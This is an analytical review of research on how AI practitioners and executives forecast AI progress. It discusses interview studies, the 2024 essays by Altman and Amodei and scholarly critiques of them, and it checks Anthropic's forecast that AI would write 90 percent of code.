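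The interviewees may also have focused on the wrong resource. They thought that the large companies' power came from having so much personal data, and Hautala and Heino likewise stress data from social media. But OpenAI owned no social network and trained its models largely on text from the public web. A small Finnish firm could have accessed the same web pages, but it could not have afforded the computing power to train such models on them.

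The other explanation is that practitioners judged progress by comparing AI with people. Many interviewees thought that a humanlike agent with real knowledge would need self-consciousness, which machines lack. Someone who measures progress that way may pay little attention to a program that writes fluent essays without being conscious. This explanation has the advantage of showing how a person could put AGI a century away, turn out to be right, and still not expect ChatGPT. But it is also untested. To support it, Hautala and Heino would have to show that practitioners who measured progress differently foresaw more.

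### Science fiction and the futures that come to mind

AI in novels and films is also usually a human-like machine, and Hautala and Heino describe the interviewees' vision of AI controlling people as "Matrix-like". For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature influenced the researchers' choice of career and research topics, how they form communities and explain their work to the public, and how they think about ethics and possible future societies.

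Inventions rarely pass directly from a story to a laboratory. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives the example of Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though his fiction often gets the credit. One of Clarke's stories did inspire Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a space elevator.

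Most of the influence Dillon found was less direct. One interviewee had wanted to become a real-life Susan Calvin, the robot expert in Isaac Asimov's stories, and went into cognitive robotics. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a "cooler" interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. At a major British AI centre, two common areas are named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this to mean she ought to read them. Dillon points out that shared reading can bring a community together but also exclude people, particularly if the favourite books are mostly by white British and American men.

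Other kinds of books also had an influence. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour, and another mentioned *Madame Bovary*. Literature influenced earlier AI researchers too. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses Herbert Simon's papers to trace the role of literature in his life and work.

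A researcher who has read Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people live alongside vastly superior machines, can picture that society in detail. This may make it seem more likely than a future that nobody has written a good story about, such as one in which AI makes insurance slightly cheaper. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction rewards drama rather than sensible problem solving, and fellow novelist Charles Stross said that writers more often intend their futures as warnings than as destinations. So if researchers take their expectations from fiction, those expectations will probably lean towards the dramatic, whether utopian or catastrophic. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard did not test this, which would require comparing the forecasts of researchers who read a lot of science fiction with those of researchers who don't.

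### Talks and podcasts by prominent people in AI

Most of the people in these interview studies are unknown to the public. The preprint *Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers* instead covers the people TIME magazine has named in its annual lists of the most influential people in AI. It uses their TED talks and podcast interviews from 2005 to 2025, and details such as their gender, race and education.

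The preprint uses computers to analyse the texts. *Word embeddings* represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar contexts get similar numbers, so a researcher can measure whether "AI" is closer to "opportunity" or to "threat". *Topic modelling* identifies groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "customer", "market" and "product", and estimates how much of each talk belongs to each group. *Sentiment analysis* scores the emotional tone. Regression then estimates how the results vary with a speaker's characteristics.

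The dominant tone was optimism and anticipation about business and industrial progress, though some speakers were more ambivalent and stressed ethical or existential concerns. White and Asian men with advanced degrees were more optimistic about technology, while women, people with less education, and Black or Brown speakers were more critical and cautious.

Part of the demographic difference may come from the speakers' jobs. TIME's lists include people who are not developers. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, says the first list included policymakers and artists, and TIME has also listed the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, a teachers' union. If the women on the lists are more often policy researchers or critics, and the men more often chief executives, a difference between jobs will look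 like a difference between the sexes. A regression can separate the two only if it also controls for each speaker's role.

Tone is also a poor guide to what someone expects. In the invented sentence "AI will help us defeat cancer, hunger and war", most of the nouns are grim, but the speaker is hopeful. More sophisticated software can account for context, but it still measures what people choose to say on stage, which is not necessarily what they expect.

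The sample is also a flawed basis for judging how well these people predicted. TIME published its first AI list in September 2023, so someone who gave a talk in 2005 is in the data only if they were prominent about two decades later. A speaker who made confident predictions in 2005, turned out to be wrong and left the field would be missing.

Other studies of public statements may bring out more conflict. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, examined what the industry said about itself in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. People have less time to prepare their message during a quarrel. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is a close reading of executives' statements and how they changed over time. A human reader can notice irony that software misses, but a reader who expects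 to find a doctrine may find it too easily.

### Staff of the leading companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed some of the people missing from the Finnish and Singaporean study for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

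The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research and whether this could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly until the process no longer needs people. Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. Researchers at frontier developers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas for them, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

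The division wasn't clean. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a frontier developer expected gradual change, not a sudden breakthrough. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models "within the next one or two years".

A few of the answers come close to being forecasts. One frontier researcher relied on the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The researcher assumed that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate was doubling every four months, and guessed that reaching 40 hours would take about five more doublings. Five doublings take 20 months,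 which puts the date around spring 2027. This is much more precise than "15 to 300 years", and it can be checked against METR's measurements if METR's tests include long enough tasks. The researcher said that the assumption was for "my own planning purposes", so it was also a technological expectation that was already guiding the researcher's decisions.

The interviews are also relevant to Hautala and Heino's idea that distance from the leading companies explains the surprise. A former employee of a frontier developer said that people inside had seen firsthand how fast the models improved and had watched successive arguments for expecting a slowdown turn out to be false. Frontier researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

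But insiders might also expect faster progress for reasons unrelated to what they have seen. Some interviewees said that firm believers tend to leave academia for the frontier developers, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. A single round of interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to follow the same researchers from before they join a company until some years later, and check whether their forecasts changed and whether those forecasts became more accurate.

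Outsiders may soon have even less information. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 out of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The main reason given was that a company selling such a model would help its rivals catch up. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies that must raise another $20 billion every year need revenue too badly to hold back a good product.

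The sample is a poor guide to how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues found some interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and their own contacts in the AI safety research training programme that funded the study, so it is unsurprising that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A single author identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted interviewees' positions for the charts.

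Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, describes her long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier developers in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026). When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea, and many said that few jobs would be left. According to Sun, the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job displacement within a few years, even when they disagree about what will happen later.

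Her question is clever because it asks researchers to apply their beliefs to someone unlike themselves. But the answers are forecasts of how AI will be adopted, and building a model gives a researcher no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or insurance firms will change their staffing. Sun's account also includes no standard set of questions and no count of the answers, so "almost everyone" and "the vast majority" are her impressions.

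She found several motives for continuing to build. Many researchers believed cures for disease and great abundance would justify the harm along the way. Others thought someone would build superintelligence regardless, so it was better to be involved. Some wanted financial security for their families before the disruption came. A small minority did not care whether people stayed in control, or preferred that AI take over. In Finland and Singapore, the worst future anyone had described was AI taking control of humanity.

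Sun's sources sounded more worried than the speakers in the TIME study, but they were different people answering different questions, so this is only weak evidence that developers are gloomier in private. People speaking anonymously aren't always gloomy, either. Richter's anonymous interviewee described sceptics laughing at AI's grand promise, whereas the researchers Sun met took the coming disruption very seriously.

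## Two chief executives' essays of 2024 and what scholars read in them

In the autumn of 2024 the heads of two frontier developers published essays about the future they hoped AI would bring. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is at least ten times as long. Altman and Amodei signed their essays and knew that investors, regulators and rivals would read them, so they may have been less free to be candid than researchers who speak anonymously about their employers. Some scholars have since treated such texts as evidence of how AI companies acquire authority over the future.

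### Altman on scale and prosperity

Altman argues in *The Intelligence Age* that people have become more capable over the centuries because each generation adds to a shared stock of knowledge and infrastructure, and that AI will add to it faster. His reason is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, "got predictably better with scale", and he expects this to continue. He predicts that people will first have AI assistants that handle tasks such as coordinating medical care, and eventually a personal team of virtual experts. At some later point, he expects AI to help build better AI and speed up science in general. He writes that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics will "eventually become commonplace".

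In his best-known sentence, Altman writes that superintelligence, which he does not define, may be "a few thousand days" away, though "it may take longer". Fortune reported the line the next day in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024), adding the word "just" in the headline. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032, but wrote that anything short of 10,000 days, or February 2052, could also count as a few thousand.

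Altman's one practical demand is for far more chips and energy. He warns that without them, AI will be so scarce that countries fight wars over it and mostly rich people use it. He expects significant changes in the labour market, both good and bad, but thinks most jobs will change more slowly than people expect.

### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he seldom writes about AI's benefits. He thinks he can do more good by working on risks, and he does not want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science fiction writer. He sets aside the question of when "powerful AI" will arrive, saying it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer (Anthropic later named early 2027). His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives. He imagines millions of copies of a Nobel-level system, each working at 10 to 100 times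 human speed and able to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. To find a position between them he borrows the economist's notion of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a world with abundant intelligence will likewise run short of something else. He lists five limits:

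- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
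- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Most of these limits may loosen with time. For instance, AI might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, or help reform clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to "route around" every limit except the laws of physics. The main uncertainty in his forecasts is how quickly it can do so.

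### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up many others, usually a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner, since scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool for editing genes. And AI could pursue many at once, because most don't depend on one another. At ten times the normal rate, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

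He is also open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in a single year. These views are consistent if progress starts slowly, while people build instruments and wait for the first experiments, and later speeds up enough to bring the average over ten years to 100 years of progress a year.

The weakest step in the argument is from faster discoveries to faster progress in biology as a whole. Suppose that the big discoveries account for half of all progress, and that AI cannot speed up the other half. If the two halves advance independently, a tenfold increase in discoveries makes biology 5.5 times as fast. But if discovery takes half of the total time before AI, and follow-up work must come after it and takes the other half, biology becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and a century of progress takes 55 years. The tenfold figure is right only if nearly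 everything else speeds up along with the discoveries.

Amodei says it mostly will, and addresses the most obvious objection, that clinical trials are slow. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need enormous studies to detect an effect. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 were approved in nine months partly because they worked so well, but also because the virus was spreading quickly, so enough unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill for researchers to see a difference. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease has to wait years for healthy people to develop it, however good the drug is. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes scientists will find early signs in the body that show whether such a drug is working.

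Some of his medical predictions would take more than the compressed century of progress he uses to justify them. He thinks cuts of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths "seem possible", citing death rates that have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. Part of the recent decline also came from people smoking less, which faster laboratory work would not have changed.

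Amodei calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, particularly among children, whereas a lifespan of 150 would require slowing ageing, a difference Amodei admits. He also concedes in a footnote that nobody may be able to tell within ten years whether the doubling has happened.

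### Poverty, democracy and work

Amodei is less confident about societies than about laboratories, because human constraints matter more there. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. On economic growth he offers only a "dream scenario", in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa rises from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, compared with roughly $13,000 in China. Reaching China's level would therefore take the full ten years and require that the population not grow. If it grew by 2.5 percent a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700.

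Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it can help either side in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that join them. In the optimistic case, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Amodei does not discuss whether a nuclear-armed adversary might act before it fell too far behind.

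He thinks people will keep their jobs for a while by doing the parts that AI does badly. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that this will no longer work, and society will need a different economic system. He mentions a universal basic income as a possible part of the new system, but thinks nobody has yet described a good replacement for the current one.

### What the essays take for granted

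| Question | Altman's assumption | Amodei's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Will the technology arrive? | AI keeps improving with scale, and developers "will solve the remaining problems" | Powerful AI arrives "reasonably soon" |
| Will people control it? | People can work out how to handle the risks | AI is aligned, meaning here that it respects human laws and interests |
| Who will benefit? | Plentiful chips and energy put AI in many hands | Companies and rich countries make a great effort to share it |
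| Who decides how to use it? | He does not discuss this | Democracies, in close cooperation with AI companies |

Amodei states the first two assumptions as conditions, so if powerful AI never comes, or comes and escapes human control, his argument is irrelevant but not refuted. Altman presents his own assumptions as conclusions, although his only support is that scaling has worked so far. That is decent evidence that AI will keep improving, but much poorer evidence that it will discover all of physics, because, as Amodei points out, physicists may lack the necessary measurements.

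### Barkett's four operations

Barkett read the two essays closely for wording that gives some people the authority to speak or decide, and found four "operations" in both.

*Self-exemption* means disowning the role of prophet and then taking it. Barkett's best example is Amodei, who complains of AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" and then predicts the end of most disease. Barkett also attributes the word "quasi-religious" to Amodei, who actually wrote "in essentially religious terms", though the meaning is close. The case against Altman is weak. Barkett cites Altman's remark about "extremely high-stakes challenges", but Altman doesn't disown the role of prophet there. Barkett also calls the remark Altman's single concession to risk, overlooking his warnings about war and about AI becoming a technology for the rich.

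*Teleological naturalization* means presenting the result of particular decisions as where history was always going. Barkett quotes Altman's phrase "the path to the Intelligence Age" and argues that a path leads to a destination that already exists. But Altman writes in the same sentence that "human will" helps pave the path. Barkett also thinks the phrase "deep learning worked" hides the choices of companies and investors, yet Altman's next version of it ends "we dedicated increasing resources to it". The term fits Amodei better. He writes that AI will help people get sooner to where humanity "was already headed", and that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because of market forces.

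*Qualified acknowledgment* is a concession that leaves the optimistic conclusion untouched, as when Altman admits to serious challenges and adds that "the upside is so tremendous". Barkett thinks Amodei's numbers have a similar effect, making guesses look like calculations. But Barkett's quotations here are unreliable. "Maybe 1000x" does not appear in Amodei's essay. Barkett also quotes Amodei as open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year. The missing words limit the claim, which Barkett says such concessions fail to do.

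*Implicit indispensability* means making a company seem necessary without advertising it. Barkett calls Anthropic "indispensable by construction" because it builds the technology on which the imagined future depends. He counts two mentions of the company in Amodei's essay, but there are four, including one in the acknowledgements. A bigger problem for Barkett's reading is that Amodei's main evidence that AI can transform biology is AlphaFold, a program from his competitor Google DeepMind. A reader could accept everything Amodei says about powerful AI and still prefer that Google build it.

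### Does the companies' position explain the pattern?

Barkett argues more broadly that competing companies have good reasons to sound different, so a pattern they share probably comes from the position they occupy. He allows that imitation and market pressure may explain some of it. Two essays are too few to separate these causes. Both are hopeful public essays, and almost any writer in that genre will mention the risks and finish with the benefits. They are also not independent, since Amodei wrote second and had previously been a senior researcher at OpenAI. Barkett calls the absence of a comparable company without the pattern "itself informative", but it mostly leaves him without a comparison. A better test would include optimists who do not run AI companies. If professors with no commercial interest in AI wrote in the same way, the companies' position could not be the main cause.

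Amodei's other writing also counts against the idea that his position compels him to write utopian essays. If it did, we would expect him to write more of them. But he says he usually talks about risks, and in September 2026, while in the same job, he published an essay urging the industry to control its pace.

Self-exemption is also hard to distinguish from ordinary hedging. Barkett tests whether the caveats narrow the later claims, introduce real alternatives or survive the rest of the essay, and he finds that Amodei's opening does none of this. But the opening does narrow the claims a little, because Amodei promises to avoid science fiction and then leaves out space exploration and puts mind uploading beyond his ten-year window. His later caveats narrow the claims considerably, since the five limits are his reason for predicting a tenfold acceleration instead of an instant transformation.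 Barkett could rightly reply that the remaining claims are still enormous, but their size doesn't make the caveats insincere.

A simpler reading is that Amodei is sincerely describing what could happen "if everything goes right". Critics should then examine the steps of his argument, including his figures for cancer and African growth. His warnings that AI may strengthen autocrats and that human labour may lose its economic value would also be strange in a sales pitch.

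The commercial reading fits Altman's essay better. Siegler noted that OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion and that the United Nations General Assembly was about to open its annual debate. He called the passage about chips and energy the "real meat" of the essay and read it as a call for governments to supply what OpenAI could not simply buy. He thought the call was self-serving but welcomed it. Barkett answers such readings by arguing that an essay of this kind also creates a role, the "authorized steward" of humanity's technological future, which the chief executive then fills. But such a role exists only if other people accept it, and Barkett did not study how readers responded.

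The clearest sign that anyone adopted Altman's vision comes from his own company. OpenAI used his phrase in *Introducing the Intelligence Age* to explain why it had bought its first Super Bowl advertisement. Siegler, a sympathetic outside reader, concluded that Altman had promised little more than superintelligence sometime in the next century.

Barkett's most useful observation is that both essays leave out futures in which AI develops more slowly or other institutions lead its development. In Amodei's essay, the people in poor countries whom he most hopes to help also have no part in deciding what to build. These gaps are real whatever caused them, so the observation does not depend on the four operations.

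### Inevitability in OpenAI's public statements

In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) went beyond a single essay and examined 44 texts about OpenAI, including blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, patents, court documents, podcasts and magazine articles. They concluded that OpenAI's leaders want the company to be both the creator of AGI and its gatekeeper. They say OpenAI draws on fear of China, contrasts Silicon Valley's ideals of freedom and openness with the threat of superintelligence, uses its original mission to justify becoming more commercial, and presents AI as the solution to global problems.

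The most revealing passage that Nieborg and colleagues quote comes from a 2023 post on governing superintelligence by Altman and two colleagues. The three wrote that stopping its development would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because the benefits are so large, the cost is falling and more groups are joining in. They concluded, "So we have to get it right." The post makes a much more explicit case for inevitability than *The Intelligence Age* does. Nieborg and colleagues reply that nobody can know every possible course of action, so the claim expresses a desire more than a fact.

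That dismisses the argument too quickly, because its premises could be true. If several well-funded groups are close to building a technology, one of them cannot prevent it by giving up. But the argument applies to a single company, and it does not follow that governments acting together would be powerless. Believing the argument can also help make it true. If every company continues because it expects the others to, superintelligence will look inevitable to all of them, even if each would have agreed to stop.

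The study is better at collecting themes than at showing how common they are. Nieborg and colleagues do not explain how they chose or coded the texts, and articles in *Wired* or the *New Yorker* contain journalists' ideas as well as OpenAI's. Their evidence does show that the company uses the argument that an AI future is unavoidable for different purposes. In January 2025 OpenAI used it to give American politicians a reason to favour investment, claiming that global funds had $175 billion waiting for AI projects and that any money the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China.

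### Can anyone check the promises?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are nearly impossible to verify in the present. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a short time and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises a transformed civilisation at some vague future time. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will do sustains attention and investment. Vagueness also helps a promise survive failure, because a company that promises a general technology, unlike one that promises a specific product such as insulin, can point to a different use.

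Much of this fits the 2024 essays. Nobody can refute "a few thousand days" before the 2050s, and Amodei's timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives. The goal has also shifted, as Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" in February 2025 and by June was writing mainly about superintelligence. However, a promise that can't be checked today is not necessarily hype, because no long-range forecast can be checked today, including warnings that AI will cause a disaster.

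Executives also make claims that people can check. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for input to these two models fell sixfold, from $30 to $5 per million tokens. His figure is closer to the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 cents per million. Later that year he set out a plan to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That rate is measurable, but he gave no date beyond saying it would take years.

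His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* has the opposite problem, since Altman attached years to several predictions but no criteria.

| Prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* | Year | Grade in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that do "real cognitive work" have arrived | 2025 | Correct on a modest reading, but a description of the present |
| Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | 2026 | Correct on a modest reading, unsettled on a strict one |
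| Robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive | 2027 | Not yet due, and already true of simple robots |
| One person can do much more than in 2020 | 2030 | Not yet due, with no measure |
| Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | 2030s | Not yet due, with no measure |

Altman's prediction for 2026 had already come true when he made it, if any useful new result counts. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved an open problem of Paul Erdős's more or less on their own. A stricter reader might require an idea that changes how experts think about their field, and might also ask whether a person or the AI chose the problem. Altman did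 not say which he meant. His robot prediction is even looser, because robot vacuum cleaners already do a task in the real world.

So Belsunces Gonçalves is right that many of these promises are hard to verify, but that is as much because they lack criteria for checking them as because they concern a distant future.

*The Gentle Singularity* also differs from Altman's 2024 essay in ways that matter for Barkett's analysis. Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, whereas in 2024 he had stressed that most jobs would change slowly. He put solving alignment first in his plan, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also named OpenAI, whose importance the earlier essay had only implied, and called it "a superintelligence research company". In *Thanks For the Memos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing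 his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz believed that by default it would not be.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a shorter letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He too thought that superintelligence was in sight, and he expected it to be settled by the end of the decade whether it would empower individuals or replace much of what they do. But he promised people a personal AI that would help them pursue their own goals, perhaps through smart glasses, which Meta sells. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The letter shows that the head of an AI company can write about humanity's future while openly competing for customers. It does not refute Barkett's theory, which he limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

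## Two dated forecasts by Anthropic: AI-written code and "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic and Amodei made two forecasts that are much easier to check than the essays of 2024. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months, a deadline that passed in September 2025. The company said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. That deadline hasn't arrived, but events in 2026 give a fair idea of whether progress has been fast enough.

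### Amodei's words about code

Amodei made the code forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. Only the 90 percent claim is a real prediction, because "may" commits him to very little.

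Amodei was answering a question about jobs. As in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected people to keep doing, for a while, whatever AI did badly. For programmers, this meant deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure. His forecast therefore allowed for a company where AI writes nearly all the code and every programmer still has a job. He later complained that people thought he was wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

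He did not say whose code he meant. "The code" most naturally means everyone's, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant his own company's. The forecast is also most likely to hold at Anthropic, since few organisations use AI as heavily.

### Was it true at Anthropic?

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction about AI-written code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported his first answer to Benioff.

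Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compared these statements with what Anthropic employees had told him privately. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, he estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines that Anthropic *merged*, meaning added to a codebase that other staff use or that the company might deploy. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. He concluded that the prediction was probably false and that Amodei should have said so plainly. Nobody else can check the private conversations, but the range Amodei himself gave for September also started well below 90 percent.

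Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. So eight months after the deadline, Anthropic still did not claim 90 percent of merged code. In a footnote, it said that its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code.

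### How the denominator changes the answer

Both figures can be correct. Suppose an engineer merges 1,000 lines of code in a week, 500 of them written by Claude, and Claude also writes 4,000 lines of short scripts that the engineer runs once and throws away. Claude has then written 50 percent of the merged code but 90 percent of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines).

Greenblatt thought something like this was happening at Anthropic. He guessed that AI wrote closer to 90 percent than 50 percent of the code that was at all useful. He judged the forecast on merged code because that is what people usually mean by the code an engineer has written. He was otherwise generous to Amodei. For example, he counted code that staff would not have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of thing they might have written.

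Even for merged code, Claude's share depends on which lines are counted. Anthropic calls its figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude writes 82, other software generates 8 and people write 10. Claude's share is then 82 percent of all the lines, but 89 percent of the lines written by Claude or people.

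Figures from other leading companies do not show that the forecast came true. Google's figure was 75 percent in April 2026. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. "Co-wrote" could include code that a person mostly typed. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies". If the companies that build the tools had not reached 90 percent by September 2025, the rest of the world had not either.

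| Whose code | 90 percent by September 2025? | Essentially all by March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | No | No |
| Leading technology companies' | Almost certainly not | No: 75 percent at Google in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's merged code | No: about 50 percent in October 2025, by Greenblatt's estimate | Probably not: more than 80 percent in May 2026 |
| All Anthropic's code, including one-off scripts | Possibly | Possibly |

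Greenblatt also tried to measure Amodei's error. He took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of about four and a half months, with a 65 percent chance that the prediction would come true within six. That left a 35 percent chance of the delay that occurred. Greenblatt thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it, so he would have put the chance of a delay at somewhat over 70 percent. This would be a modest lead, and Greenblatt was guessing after the event what probabilities he would have given.

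Greenblatt now expected AI's share to reach 90 percent 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Given Anthropic's figure for May 2026, the fourteenth month, he may also have been slightly too optimistic. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of his company's code, and he said so when the share was still small, but his timeline was too short, probably by a factor of two or three.

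### Why more code is not the same as more output

AI can write 90 percent of the code without doing 90 percent of the work, because it can reach a very high share by adding code, without replacing much of what people used to write. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent was still 1.6 times as much code as the engineer merged in 2024. Some of that 20 percent came from other software, or from Claude without Anthropic's records showing it, so engineers may well have been typing less than before.

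Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Greenblatt had guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A commenter on his post doubted this, arguing that engineers at a good company are responsible for what they merge, so a gain that small would mean that code quality had collapsed.

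Code can work well without mattering much, a possibility the reader's argument leaves out. An engineer might ask Claude for a web page that displays the results of one experiment. Nobody would have spent two days building that page by hand, and it may be flawless and still save only ten minutes. But some of the extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

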